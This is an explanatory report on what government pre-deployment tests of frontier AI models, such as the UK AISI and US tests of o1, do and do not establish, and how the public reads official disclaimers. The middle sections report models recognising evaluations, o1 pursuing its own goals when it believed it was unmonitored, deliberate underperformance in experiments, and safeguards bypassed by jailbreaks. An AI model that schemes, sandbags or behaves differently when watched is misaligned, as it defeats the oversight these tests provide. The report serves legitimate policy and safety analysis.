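# Implied endorsement and blame when governments test frontier AI models

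## What government testers do, and what they say a test means

The governments of the United Kingdom and the United States test some of the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, before their developers release them. The British tester is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. The American tester, CAISI, is a small centre in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Neither body licenses models, and both have stated in print that a test is not a verdict on safety. People may still take it as one. The impression that a body vouches for a product, when it has not said so,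 is called implied endorsement.

In 2024 staff at both institutes tested OpenAI's model o1 for, among other things, its skill at breaking into computers, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint report on it in December, the month OpenAI released the model. If a criminal were to use o1 to break into a hospital's network, OpenAI could say that two governments had examined the model's hacking ability first. The governments could say that they never called the model safe and that OpenAI decided to release it. Both answers would be accurate, but the hospital still would not know who was supposed to have caught the danger. The worry behind this hypothetical is real. In covert tests in spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained information from each that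 could help someone carry out an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

### Testing, certification, approval and clearance

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it. The test produces findings, such as how many of forty tasks the model solved. Certification goes further by formally stating that a product or process meets a stated standard, so it requires a written standard and someone to sign the statement. Approval is a decision by a body with legal power to permit or refuse release, as a medicines regulator has over a new drug. "Clearance" is used more loosely. In everyday speech, a government "cleared" a model if the model was released after a government test, whether or not the tester could have stopped it.

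The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) compares AI testing with car testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the crash data, and sets national safety standards. Someone who trusts a car because of this work can point to a standard. Frontier AI models are also tested, and some of the data is published, but there is very little by way of a standard for a certificate to refer to. In 2024 UK AISI described the testing of advanced AI as a science with almost no established best practice. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) behave in the real world.

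### How a test runs

Testing starts with an agreement, because both institutes depend on the companies' consent. In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign. Their agreements gave CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

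Government testing in Britain started from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where a number of countries and the leading AI companies recognised the importance of working together on testing the next generation of models. UK AISI does not have the staff to test every model. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it chooses models by estimating how likely they are to have harmful capabilities, based on factors such as how much computing power was used in training and how accessible the model will be. The institute admits that these are rough proxies. The absence of a government test is therefore weak evidence about a model, because the developer may have declined or the institute may have been busy with another one.

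Testers often get a version of the model that no customer will use. Developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, because a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen reveals little about what it could explain if someone persuaded it to answer. Testers who want to measure the underlying capability must therefore break through the refusals themselves or ask the developer to switch them off. The version of o1 that the two institutes examined lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. It also had faults in how it called software tools and formatted its answers, which the testers had to work around.

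Government testers differ in what they look for. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post published before the institute changed its name, lists misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, the ability of systems to act on their own in ways that limit human oversight, and the strength of the developer's safeguards. CAISI concentrates on national security. Experts from across government may join its evaluations and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place in classified settings. The two institutes together tested o1 on biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development. If the released model had given someone ruinous financial advice, that harm would have been outside what either institute set out to measure in that test.

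Tests also vary widely in depth. UK AISI described three tiers, which it called an ideal end state rather than its settled practice. The lightest tier consists of automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If these tests find something worrying, staff spend another week or two on the standard tier, which adds manual attempts to draw out the model's abilities and some work by outside experts. The most intensive tier can take several weeks and may include studies of whether people do better at a harmful task with the model than without it. All of this must fit into the time the developer allows before launch.

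According to the o1 report, staff first ran draft tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that made the model appear weaker than it was. They adjusted the prompts and the test environment, ran everything, found that some problems remained, went back to the practice set, and ran everything again. The American cyber test had 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. The model had ten attempts at each, with up to 100 messages per attempt to find the hidden answer. It solved 45% of the challenges at least once, against 35% for the best comparison model. The British cyber test had 47 challenges, most of them privately developed. Of those its experts graded as suitable for a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model solved 90%. Specialists from two US security agencies also read the transcripts of the American tests and gave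 opinions on how realistic the tasks were.

US AISI and UK AISI reported these numbers as estimates, alongside estimates for other models. They set no score above which o1 would have counted as too dangerous to release, so none of the numbers is a pass or a fail. UK AISI had at that time begun to work out such thresholds, aiming to decide in advance which results would exceed them. Until a tester has done that, it is inaccurate to say that a model "passed" a government test.

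The testers then give their findings to the developer. The two institutes gave OpenAI their initial results on o1 before the release. Sharing findings is probably the most useful part of a test in practice, because a company that learns of a specific way to break its safeguards can fix them. CAISI lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of its agreements. The developer decides what to fix, and whether and when to release the model.

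The last step is publication, and the two bodies have promised little of it. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody can train a model to pass its tests, and aims to publish only selected results. The Congressional Research Service observes that the early American agreements made no provision for public transparency. The joint report on o1, which includes methods, scores and caveats, therefore discloses more than readers can usually expect. The developer can publish its own account in the system card, the document in which a company reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. If the government publishes nothing, that account may be the only one the public sees.

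### What the testers disclaim

Both governments saw early on that their tests could be misread. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, the UK government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The government also conceded that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do or give assurance that safeguards work.

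Three months later UK AISI repeated these points and added two more. Its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety", and it gives feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". The second phrase is a legal disclaimer, apparently meant to stop the developer that receives the feedback from relying on the findings as if the state had guaranteed them.

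The o1 report has the fullest caveats. US AISI and UK AISI told readers not to take the results as an indication of whether any system is "safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings preliminary and partial, tied to one moment and one version of the model, and said that judging risk needs other information that they had not gathered. They also made two separate statements about endorsement. The first is that the comparison between models is not an endorsement of any system's abilities or suitability for a task. The second is that naming a commercial product in the report does not imply a recommendation by NIST or the British science department. The first was plainly written with AI models in mind, while the second reads like stock wording for laboratory reports, which have to name the equipment used.

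The testers have given two reasons for not certifying systems as safe. The first is that UK AISI considers the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurances that a particular system is safe. The second is that UK AISI is not a regulator. Better science could remove the first reason within a few years, but only a change in the law could remove the second.

Other passages in the same documents suggest that government testing is a reason for confidence. The founding paper presents government evaluation as a service "independent of commercial pressures" and expresses the hope that the institute's work will "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI. The evaluation paper of 2024 calls UK AISI a "secondary check" and a "supplementary layer of oversight". *Early lessons* argues that third-party tests can verify companies' claims about safety, and that this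 supports public confidence. These passages do not strictly contradict the rest of the documents, because an institute can make people more confident in the industry as a whole, by catching problems that companies would have missed, without vouching for any one model. But someone who reads in a news story that the government tested a product, and that the product is now on sale, may well miss that distinction. CAISI's announcement of May 2026 describes the evaluations as rigorous measurement in the public interest and contains no warning that an evaluation is not a finding of safety.

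### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

American testing became more formal on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3(a) orders several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order makes no provision for telling the public.

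Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether its model counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The 30 days are counted back from the date on which the developer plans to give the model to those partners. Press accounts, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, have tended to shorten this to 30 days before release. But if the partners have the model for two months before the public gets it, the government's access may end well before the public version is finished.

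The order also contains legal disclaimers. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the framework is testing and cannot be approval, as those terms are used above. Section 5(c) provides that the order creates no right or benefit enforceable in court against the United States, its agencies, its officers or any other person. Such clauses are routine in executive orders. Because of this one, neither the victim of a harmful model nor a developer who wanted a review and did not get one can base a claim on the order itself. The clause does not settle whether either could sue under other law.

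Section 3(c) withholds a power only under one section of one order, and section 5(a) leaves intact whatever authority agencies already have by law. The administration has intervened against a model by another route. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This complicates the testers' position somewhat, because someone who knows about that intervention could reasonably infer that the government is content with the models it leaves alone. The inference is shaky, since officials may not have looked at those models, or may have looked and lacked grounds to act, but no disclaimer in the order addresses it.

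The Congressional Research Service also listed ways a voluntary scheme can miss risks. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find them.

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, and a White House official said that they met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start to use it. Accounts of what the companies knew do not quite match. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, published on the day of a White House briefing for the industry, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were still waiting to see the details. *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, from the Croatian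 outlet tportal, cited Axios in reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. Both accounts can be true if the final text differed from the draft. tportal also reported that the criteria for coverage and the method for assessing cyber capabilities will go only to the developers and researchers who need them.

CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Semafor's sources expected it to mirror the evaluations already under way, and if they are right, the practical change may be small. Secrecy still matters for implied endorsement. Readers can see on the first page of the o1 report what the testers refused to claim, but if a developer announces that its model went through the new federal review, they cannot find out what the review involved or whether officials attached any caveat to it.

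### CAISI in the autumn of 2026

The Associated Press reported that the administration hired a CAISI director in April and fired him within days. Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November the centre still had no permanent leader. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

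The reporting line also shifted, although the evidence is second-hand. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, described a looser arrangement in which CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

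Critics told the Associated Press that they feared political interference, with findings altered or muted to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Neither group mentioned how it would affect the way outsiders interpret a test. It is fairly easy to separate a measurement laboratory's technical finding from the government's opinion of a product. Outsiders have less reason to do so if the people who produce the finding answer to the White House, and a release that follows their test will look more like one with the administration's approval.

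CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported, and in August members of Congress began asking why its public reports on the safety of particular AI systems had ceased. A partial exception came on 28 October, when the company Scale AI published DualChem through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem is a benchmark, or set of test questions, meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. A company's benchmark does not replace a government report on how a named model performed. The American disclaimers also used to appear in those reports, so the public has lost that source for them.

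A bill now before Congress would turn testing into something close to approval. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before a first release or after substantial changes, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A model could therefore reach the public either because the NSA had finished its review and was satisfied or because it had run out of time, and customers couldn't tell which unless somebody published that information.

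## What a clean test result shows, and what it leaves unknown

Suppose a government tester examines a model and reports no concerns, and the developer then releases it. To conclude that the model is safe, an outsider has to assume that the tests covered the risks that matter, that they revealed the model's full capabilities, that the released version behaves like the tested one, and that people will use it in roughly the conditions the testers expected. Any of these assumptions can be false even if nobody made a mistake.

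### How far a clean result should move an estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10% of new models have a serious flaw, and that the tests never flag a sound model. The tests cover 40% of the ways in which a serious flaw could show and detect 60% of the flaws within that part, so they catch 24% of serious flaws overall. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed and the tests catch 24 of them. Of the 976 models with a clean result, 76 are flawed, so a clean result lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to about 7.8%.

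In general, if *p* is the prior chance of a flaw, *c* the share of ways covered and *d* the share detected within it, then

P(flaw given a clean result) = *p*(1 − *cd*) / (1 − *pcd*).

A reader who assumes that a government test catches 95% of all flaws would put 0.95 in place of *cd* in the formula, get 5 flawed models out of 905, and conclude that the chance of a flaw is about 0.55%, some fourteen times too low. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption about the test is wrong, and the words "no alarm" would not correct it.

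Even if testers detected every flaw in the part they cover, a model with a clean result would have a 6.25% chance of being flawed, because 60 of the 100 flawed models have flaws outside that part. Doubling the coverage to 80% while leaving detection at 60% would lower the chance further, to about 5.5%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research lab of the security company APIsec, gives a more general version of this calculation. A clean result over *n* independent trials multiplies the odds of a flaw by [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ, where *q*₁ is the chance that a trial draws harmful behaviour from an unsafe model and *q*₀ is the same chance for an acceptable one. In the example above, *n* is 1, *q*₁ is 0.24 and *q*₀ is zero, so a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.76. With a higher *q*₀, the same result would be weaker evidence of safety.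 If an attack method succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure is no evidence of which kind the tester had.

### Risks outside the test

Nobody knows the real value of *c* for a frontier model, since that would require a list of all the ways the model could do harm. The names of the tested areas can also mislead, because "tested for cyber risk" may mean that the institute tested only some cyber risks. UK AISI found that performance varies greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one kind does not show how much a model could help with another.

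According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), one of the main limits of evaluation is that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail. In one of the report's examples, researchers got past models' safety training simply by putting harmful requests into the past tense. A tester who had not tried this would have reported that the refusals held.

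### Capabilities the test fails to draw out

A model may also fail a test it could have passed with more time, better tools or better instructions. UK AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a system as a motivated user could.

Much of the recent evidence is about computing budgets, which testers measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI, no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in AISI's testing, models solved about 8% of cyber tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens. Yet AISI caps one of its main series of cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over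 time, and it acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the cap understates what models can do.

The error is larger on long tasks because they run out of budget first, and a long, many-step attack is more worrying than a short exercise. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) works through a theoretical case of this kind, in which tests detect dangers well up to a certain level and poorly above it. Past that level, the testers' estimates fall increasingly far below the truth, and a model can cross a danger threshold unnoticed.

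A model's test results can depend heavily on the setup, as they did for OpenAI's o1. METR, a research nonprofit, gave o1 multi-step computer tasks. With a simple setup, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market, but after modest adjustments it performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR attributed roughly 70% of the remaining failures to likely spurious causes, such as using the tools incorrectly. In the o1 system card, which relays these results, OpenAI (2024) told readers to treat its own risk tests as a lower bound. That is a fair description, but deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound.

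### Models that recognise tests

Tests may also miss things because models can often tell when they are being tested, a problem researchers have paid more attention to since 2025. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), two of them from UK AISI, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked the models to tell them apart. They scored the answers using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

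Li and colleagues say they measured an ability to spot a test when asked. A model with that ability may never consider the question unprompted, or may consider it and behave no differently. Some evidence does link awareness of testing to behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers changed how readily a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested. In the o1 system card, OpenAI reports a finding by the evaluation company Apollo Research that in 37% of scenarios o1 pursued its developer's goals when it believed it was being evaluated, but switched to its own when it believed it was deployed with little oversight. Apollo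 had designed those scenarios to provoke scheming, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real. This is more of a concern for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of what it can do. If a tester tells a model to break into a practice network, recognising the exercise does not make the model less able. The result is misleading only if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers have observed in experiments. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

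Running more tests may not solve this. Under Kaur's formula, a large number of trials strengthens the evidence only if the trials are independent. If a model recognises the whole series as a test and follows one policy throughout, later clean answers add very little evidence beyond the first.

### Which o1 did they test?

Developers often keep changing a model while outsiders test it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that independent organisations have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch, so the final version may not exist when testing begins.

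It is unclear from the public record how far the tested versions of o1 differed from the released one. The version that US AISI and UK AISI tested had the missing safeguards and tool faults mentioned earlier, although their joint report describes it as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024", which sounds like the public model. The institutes also wrote that their report "makes no claims about the performance of other versions". OpenAI wrote in its system card that the two institutes had tested "a version" of o1, that METR had tested "an earlier checkpoint" (a saved state from earlier in training), and that OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks had used a "near-final" model.

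The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, considered this much more serious than a technicality. Some of o1's published scores were lower than those of its predecessor, o1-preview. For example, o1 solved 13% of college-level hacking challenges, while o1-preview solved 25%. The post quotes Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, as saying that the company had run the risk tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and that the released model was better. OpenAI did not give thezvi a substantive answer within two days.

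Roon's remarks are informal posts about OpenAI's own tests and do not directly concern the governments' tests. They are consistent with the system card, which also attributes the lower hacking scores largely to weaker instruction-following. The card noted that figures for the production model might vary, but the term "near-final" gave readers little reason to expect a noticeable difference. thezvi also assumed that METR had the final model, which the card contradicts. That a close reader made this mistake suggests the card was unclear.

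The differences between the tested and released versions of o1 affect the government test results in opposite ways. Missing safeguards make the tested version more likely to help with an attack, while faulty tool use makes it less capable of doing so. The released o1 may have been harder to misuse through ordinary requests but more dangerous to computer networks once a user got past its refusals. The published figures are not enough to work out the net effect.

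In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had finished the simulation "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts but had failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial control systems. The institute warned that this failure did not necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking such systems, since it had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. In May, the institute reported that a newer checkpoint of the model had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be partly luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the "Cooling Tower" result. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's partners received the newer checkpoint, so a partner who relied on the April results would have underestimated the model.

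### Changes after release

Even a perfect test of the released version goes out of date. UK AISI lists changes that might call for a new test: the developer connects the model to web search or other software, lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own material), or increases the amount of text it can handle. Some changes are outside the developer's control, such as when a third party publishes a new agent framework (software that lets a model act in many steps) or somebody discovers a new way around the safeguards.

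Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways the usual tests do not detect. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

Developers know about the problem and try to leave a margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which includes "headroom" for the possibility that someone modifies or steals the model in the months after testing. The company acknowledges in the same policy that estimating these effects is "very difficult given the state of research today".

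### What a narrow test is good for

A clean result still has value. In the invented example, 40 of the 1,000 models have a flaw in the area that the tests cover. Only 16 of the 976 models with a clean result have such a flaw, so the chance of one falls from 4% to about 1.6%. The chance of a flaw elsewhere stays at about 6%. Somebody who worries mainly about the tested risk therefore learns a good deal, which is not visible in the modest overall figure.

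Kaur defends safety tests on similar grounds, arguing that they are informative about particular claims and that the useful question is which ones. For example, 520 test prompts can help distinguish a model that does harm once in 100 prompts from one that does harm once in 200. If none of the 520 elicits harm, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of nearly 14. But if the question is whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, the same result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, about as small a change as in the invented example. Kaur compared eight existing test suites with this standard and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

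Government testers care most about rare, catastrophic harms, which ordinary prompts are unlikely to reveal. But they do more than count bad answers to a fixed list of prompts. By Kaur's formula, if a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one clean run yields as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a harm that occurs once in 1,000. These success rates are illustrative, and no government tester has published its own.

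Comparing a model with existing ones can also be useful. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the public summary of their joint test, reports that o1 performed largely on a par with models already available, apart from some extra skill at cryptography challenges. If that held for the released version, o1 gave attackers little in those areas that they could not already get. A positive finding is even stronger evidence, because once a model has completed a simulated attack from start to finish, nobody needs to ask whether the testers tried hard enough. However, AISI cautions that its simulations have no active defenders and are easier targets than many real networks.

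### What silence conveys

Outsiders often don't see the test results. They know that the government tests models, as it does under the unpublished American framework, and that a model has been released. If they believe a developer would hold back any model that raised alarm in testing, the release suggests to them that the model passed.

In the invented example, this inference is sound as long as the belief is true. If developers withhold the 24 models that the tests catch, 7.8% of the released models are flawed, the same share as after a published clean result. If developers instead repair every flaw the testers find and then release the models, the share is 7.6%. But the testers cannot stop a release. If developers release half of the 24 unrepaired and withhold the rest, 88 of the 988 released models are flawed, or 8.9%. If they release all 24 unrepaired, the share returns to 10% and the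 public learns nothing from the release.

What readers can infer from silence also depends on who is silent. A company that is free to publish its results, and usually does when they are flattering, invites some suspicion when it stops. If a government keeps every result secret, its silence is no evidence about any one model. A commentator on the American framework, writing in Semafor, thought that secrecy does nothing for confidence in the government's ability to evaluate models, but also that officials might reasonably want to keep what they learn about cyber offence and defence private.

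If a tester publishes all its results, its methods and the version tested, outsiders can estimate coverage and detection themselves and have to guess only about later use. They can also catch mistakes, as with the o1 results, where either the full report or the public summary must be wrong about the model's score on the British apprentice-level hacking tasks. The full report gives 46%, equal to the best comparison model, while the summary gives 36%, ten points below it.

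When a tester publishes only some results, what they show depends on how it chose them. The o1 summary states that UK AISI was not publishing its biology findings "at this time", and gives no reason. The findings may have been alarming, too sensitive to print, or unremarkable, but readers at least know they exist. If a tester released only favourable results and never listed the other tests it had run, outsiders could not tell how many results were missing.

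When nothing is published, outsiders have to guess whether this model was tested, how good the test was, and how the developer responds to bad results. In the invented example, their estimates of the chance of a serious flaw could range from about 0.5% to 10%, depending on those guesses.

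## How people read official approvals, seals and disclaimers

Most evidence on whether people overrate official checks comes from medicines and dietary supplements. A check may change whether people believe a product is safe, whether they are willing to use it, and whom they hold responsible if it fails. The first two can differ, although studies often combine them under the word "trust". A patient with no good alternative may take a drug she doubts, and a company may buy an AI model that worries its lawyers because its competitors already have it.

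### What Americans think FDA approval means

Unlike the AI testers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the power of approval. But an approved drug may have only a small benefit, or serious undiscovered side effects. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two medical researchers at Dartmouth, examined how many people know this in an online trial with 2,944 US adults. They drew the sample at random from a panel of more than 60,000 households (White River Junction Veterans Affairs Medical Center's registry entry for the trial, *Testing the effect of a caution for drugs approved on surrogate outcomes*). Henry (2011) reported in *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* that 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

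Schwartz and Woloshin also tested whether a short explanation would help. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs. The FDA had approved one because it lowered cholesterol and the other because it reduced heart attacks. A control group got no explanation. A second group read that a drug with the first kind of evidence does not always improve patients' health, and a third read the same text plus advice to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks. After a fresh randomisation, participants chose between a new heartburn drug and one that the FDA had approved eight years earlier. This time the explanation was that it takes time to establish the safety of new drugs. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) gives the results:

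| | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the cholesterol drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Would request that drug if their doctor recommended the other | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
| Considered the older heartburn drug safer | 31% | 45% | 46% |

The explanations, only 23 and 37 words long, shifted choices by 12 and 19 percentage points. Adding advice had almost no further effect, which suggests that people had lacked information rather than instructions. Still, nearly half of those who read about the risks of new drugs did not choose the older one, and all the choices were hypothetical. The gains also concern only the choice between two drugs, and someone could learn that new drugs are riskier but still think that FDA approval rules out serious side effects.

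In a more recent survey, caveats about a new drug seemed to reduce people's willingness to take it much more than their certainty that it would work. *Communication of information about new cancer drugs* (Cherla) reports the survey, which described a newly approved lung cancer drug to 1,105 US adults in May 2025. Of these, 67.4% said they would be likely to take it in the patient's position, though only 37.1% were certain that it would work well. Each participant then read one of five short caveats, for example that researchers had only shown that the drug shrinks tumours. Willingness fell to 57.3%. Certainty fell only to 34.5%, a change small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because few people had been certain to begin with. However, everyone read a caveat, so there was no control group, and people who answer the same question twice may change their answer because they think the researcher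 expects it.

People also disagree about what approval means. In a qualitative study of cancer patients, *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, almost all participants knew that the FDA approves new cancer drugs, but few knew that it has different ways of approving them. Some thought approval meant that a drug was safe and effective, while others thought it meant that the drug helped most people or worked better than the standard treatment.

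The 39% and 25% figures are probably weak evidence about frontier AI. The FDA is famous and can block a product, while many people who read that "the government" tested a model will never have heard of UK AISI or CAISI. They may infer less from such a test than from FDA approval, or assume that any government test works like the FDA's. The finding about short explanations is more likely to apply to frontier AI, at least for people who read one just before they choose.

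### The disclaimer on dietary supplements

American companies can sell dietary supplements without FDA approval, so many packages carry a notice that the FDA has not evaluated the maker's claims. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* summarises a *Health Affairs* review of 11 studies of this notice. Consumers either missed the notice or reported that it did not change their view of the product. When researchers randomly showed people products with or without it, opinions hardly differed, and many people who saw the notice still believed that the FDA had evaluated the product. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly agreed that a government agency must approve products such as weight-loss supplements for effectiveness before they can be sold.

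The trade magazine MM&M, citing the same review, reports that FDA approval did make people think a product was safer. A notice that the FDA had not evaluated the product, however, did little to lower their confidence. MM&M also reports that many consumers dismissed the notice as "a mandatory statement of liability protection", so they learned nothing from it about the product. People could easily dismiss UK AISI's statement that it gives feedback "without any representations or warranties" in the same way.

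Placement is part of the problem. Hua, Granger and colleagues (2021) never found the notice on the front of the weight-loss and muscle-building products they examined in *A content analysis of marketing on the packages of dietary supplements*. Products with the notice also made more marketing claims, an average of 7.4 against 5.5 for those without it, according to *Regulation of Food Supplements and Pharmacists' Responsibility in Professional Practice*. This is partly because the law requires the notice only when a company makes certain claims. The FDA may now relax its rules on the notice, and Pharmacy Times' *FDA May Relax Dietary Supplement Warning Label Rules* reports a concern that more consumers would then assume official endorsement. If the reviewers are right that the notice does little to help consumers, the change would cause little harm.

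*Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* (Assadourian, Peterson and Navar, 2025) used two randomised surveys, with 4,403 US adults in total, to study whether people infer more from a vague health claim than it states. Among those who saw a fish oil label without a health claim, 53.9% thought the product would probably reduce the risk of a heart attack. The figure was 62.5% among those whose label said "supports heart health", although the law does not allow companies to use that phrase to claim that a product prevents disease. It was 60.3% in a third group, who saw an FDA-permitted claim that fish oil "may reduce" the risk of heart disease, with a caveat in smaller type on the back that the research was not conclusive. No group saw this claim without its caveat, so the effect of the caveat alone is unknown, but it did not cancel the effect of the claim.

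The heart labels did not make people more likely to think that fish oil prevents cancer or osteoporosis. If people treat AI tests similarly, someone who reads that a model "was tested for cyber risk" may conclude that criminals cannot use it for hacking, but not that its medical advice is sound. The labels made no significant difference among people who already took fish oil, but among those who did not, "supports heart health" raised belief in protection against heart attacks from 43.3% to 56.0%. News of a government test may likewise most influence people who have not yet used the model.

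The supplement notice tells shoppers that the agency has not evaluated a claim, whereas an AI institute has to explain in its disclaimer that it examined the product but does not vouch for it, which is harder to get across. The permitted fish oil claim and the cancer drug caveats are closer comparisons, because both tell people that officials looked at the evidence and that the evidence has limits.

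### When a caveat works

The FDA sensibly expects a disclaimer on a health claim to make people rate the evidence for that claim lower than they would without it. In the agency's own experiment, disclaimers in words alone met this standard on supplements for only some of the claims. When the FDA tried letter grades, disclaimers on claims in the two strongest classes of evidence, A and B, raised people's ratings, perhaps because even a B from a regulator looked like a good mark.

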